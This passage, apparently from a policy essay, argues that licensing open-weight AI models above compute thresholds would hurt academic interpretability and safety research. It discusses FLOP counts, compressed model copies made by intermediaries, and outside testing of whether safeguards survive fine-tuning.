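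Requiring a licence to release models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would probably not have affected either study. The largest models in the second study are versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which took roughly 6 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered those two and some of the middle-sized ones, but none of the models in the letter-counting study.

Existing weights would also remain available unless the law restricted possession. Both studies mostly used models more than a year old, so interpretability research wouldn't stop as soon as a rule took effect. The harm would grow as researchers explained old models in more detail but had to guess whether the same explanations held for the models in use.

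Small groups also depend on people who repackage models. The 70-billion-parameter models in the second study ran in a compressed form that uses 4 bits per parameter and takes up about 35 gigabytes, compared with 140 at the usual precision. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a growing layer of such intermediaries between the original developers and users. Unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face. A law that required a separate licence for each copy would burden these intermediaries first, and many academics would lose the only versions their machines can run.

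The strongest open models are already too large for such groups to use. The largest open model that a Chinese laboratory released in the first seven months of 2026 has 2.78 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill 29 of the 48-gigabyte cards. A rule that withheld only models of this size would mainly affect well-equipped universities, public computing centres and companies.

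Those groups are also the best placed to do some important safety work. To learn whether a powerful model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, outsiders have to fine-tune that model, because results from an 8-billion-parameter model may not apply to it. A licensing authority would need this evidence to decide which releases to allow. It could require applicants to give selected researchers the weights before a decision, and Illinois's law already doesn't count sharing a model mainly for research as deployment. But if the company chose the researchers, it could leave out its critics, and if the authority chose them, a small university group would still need permission.
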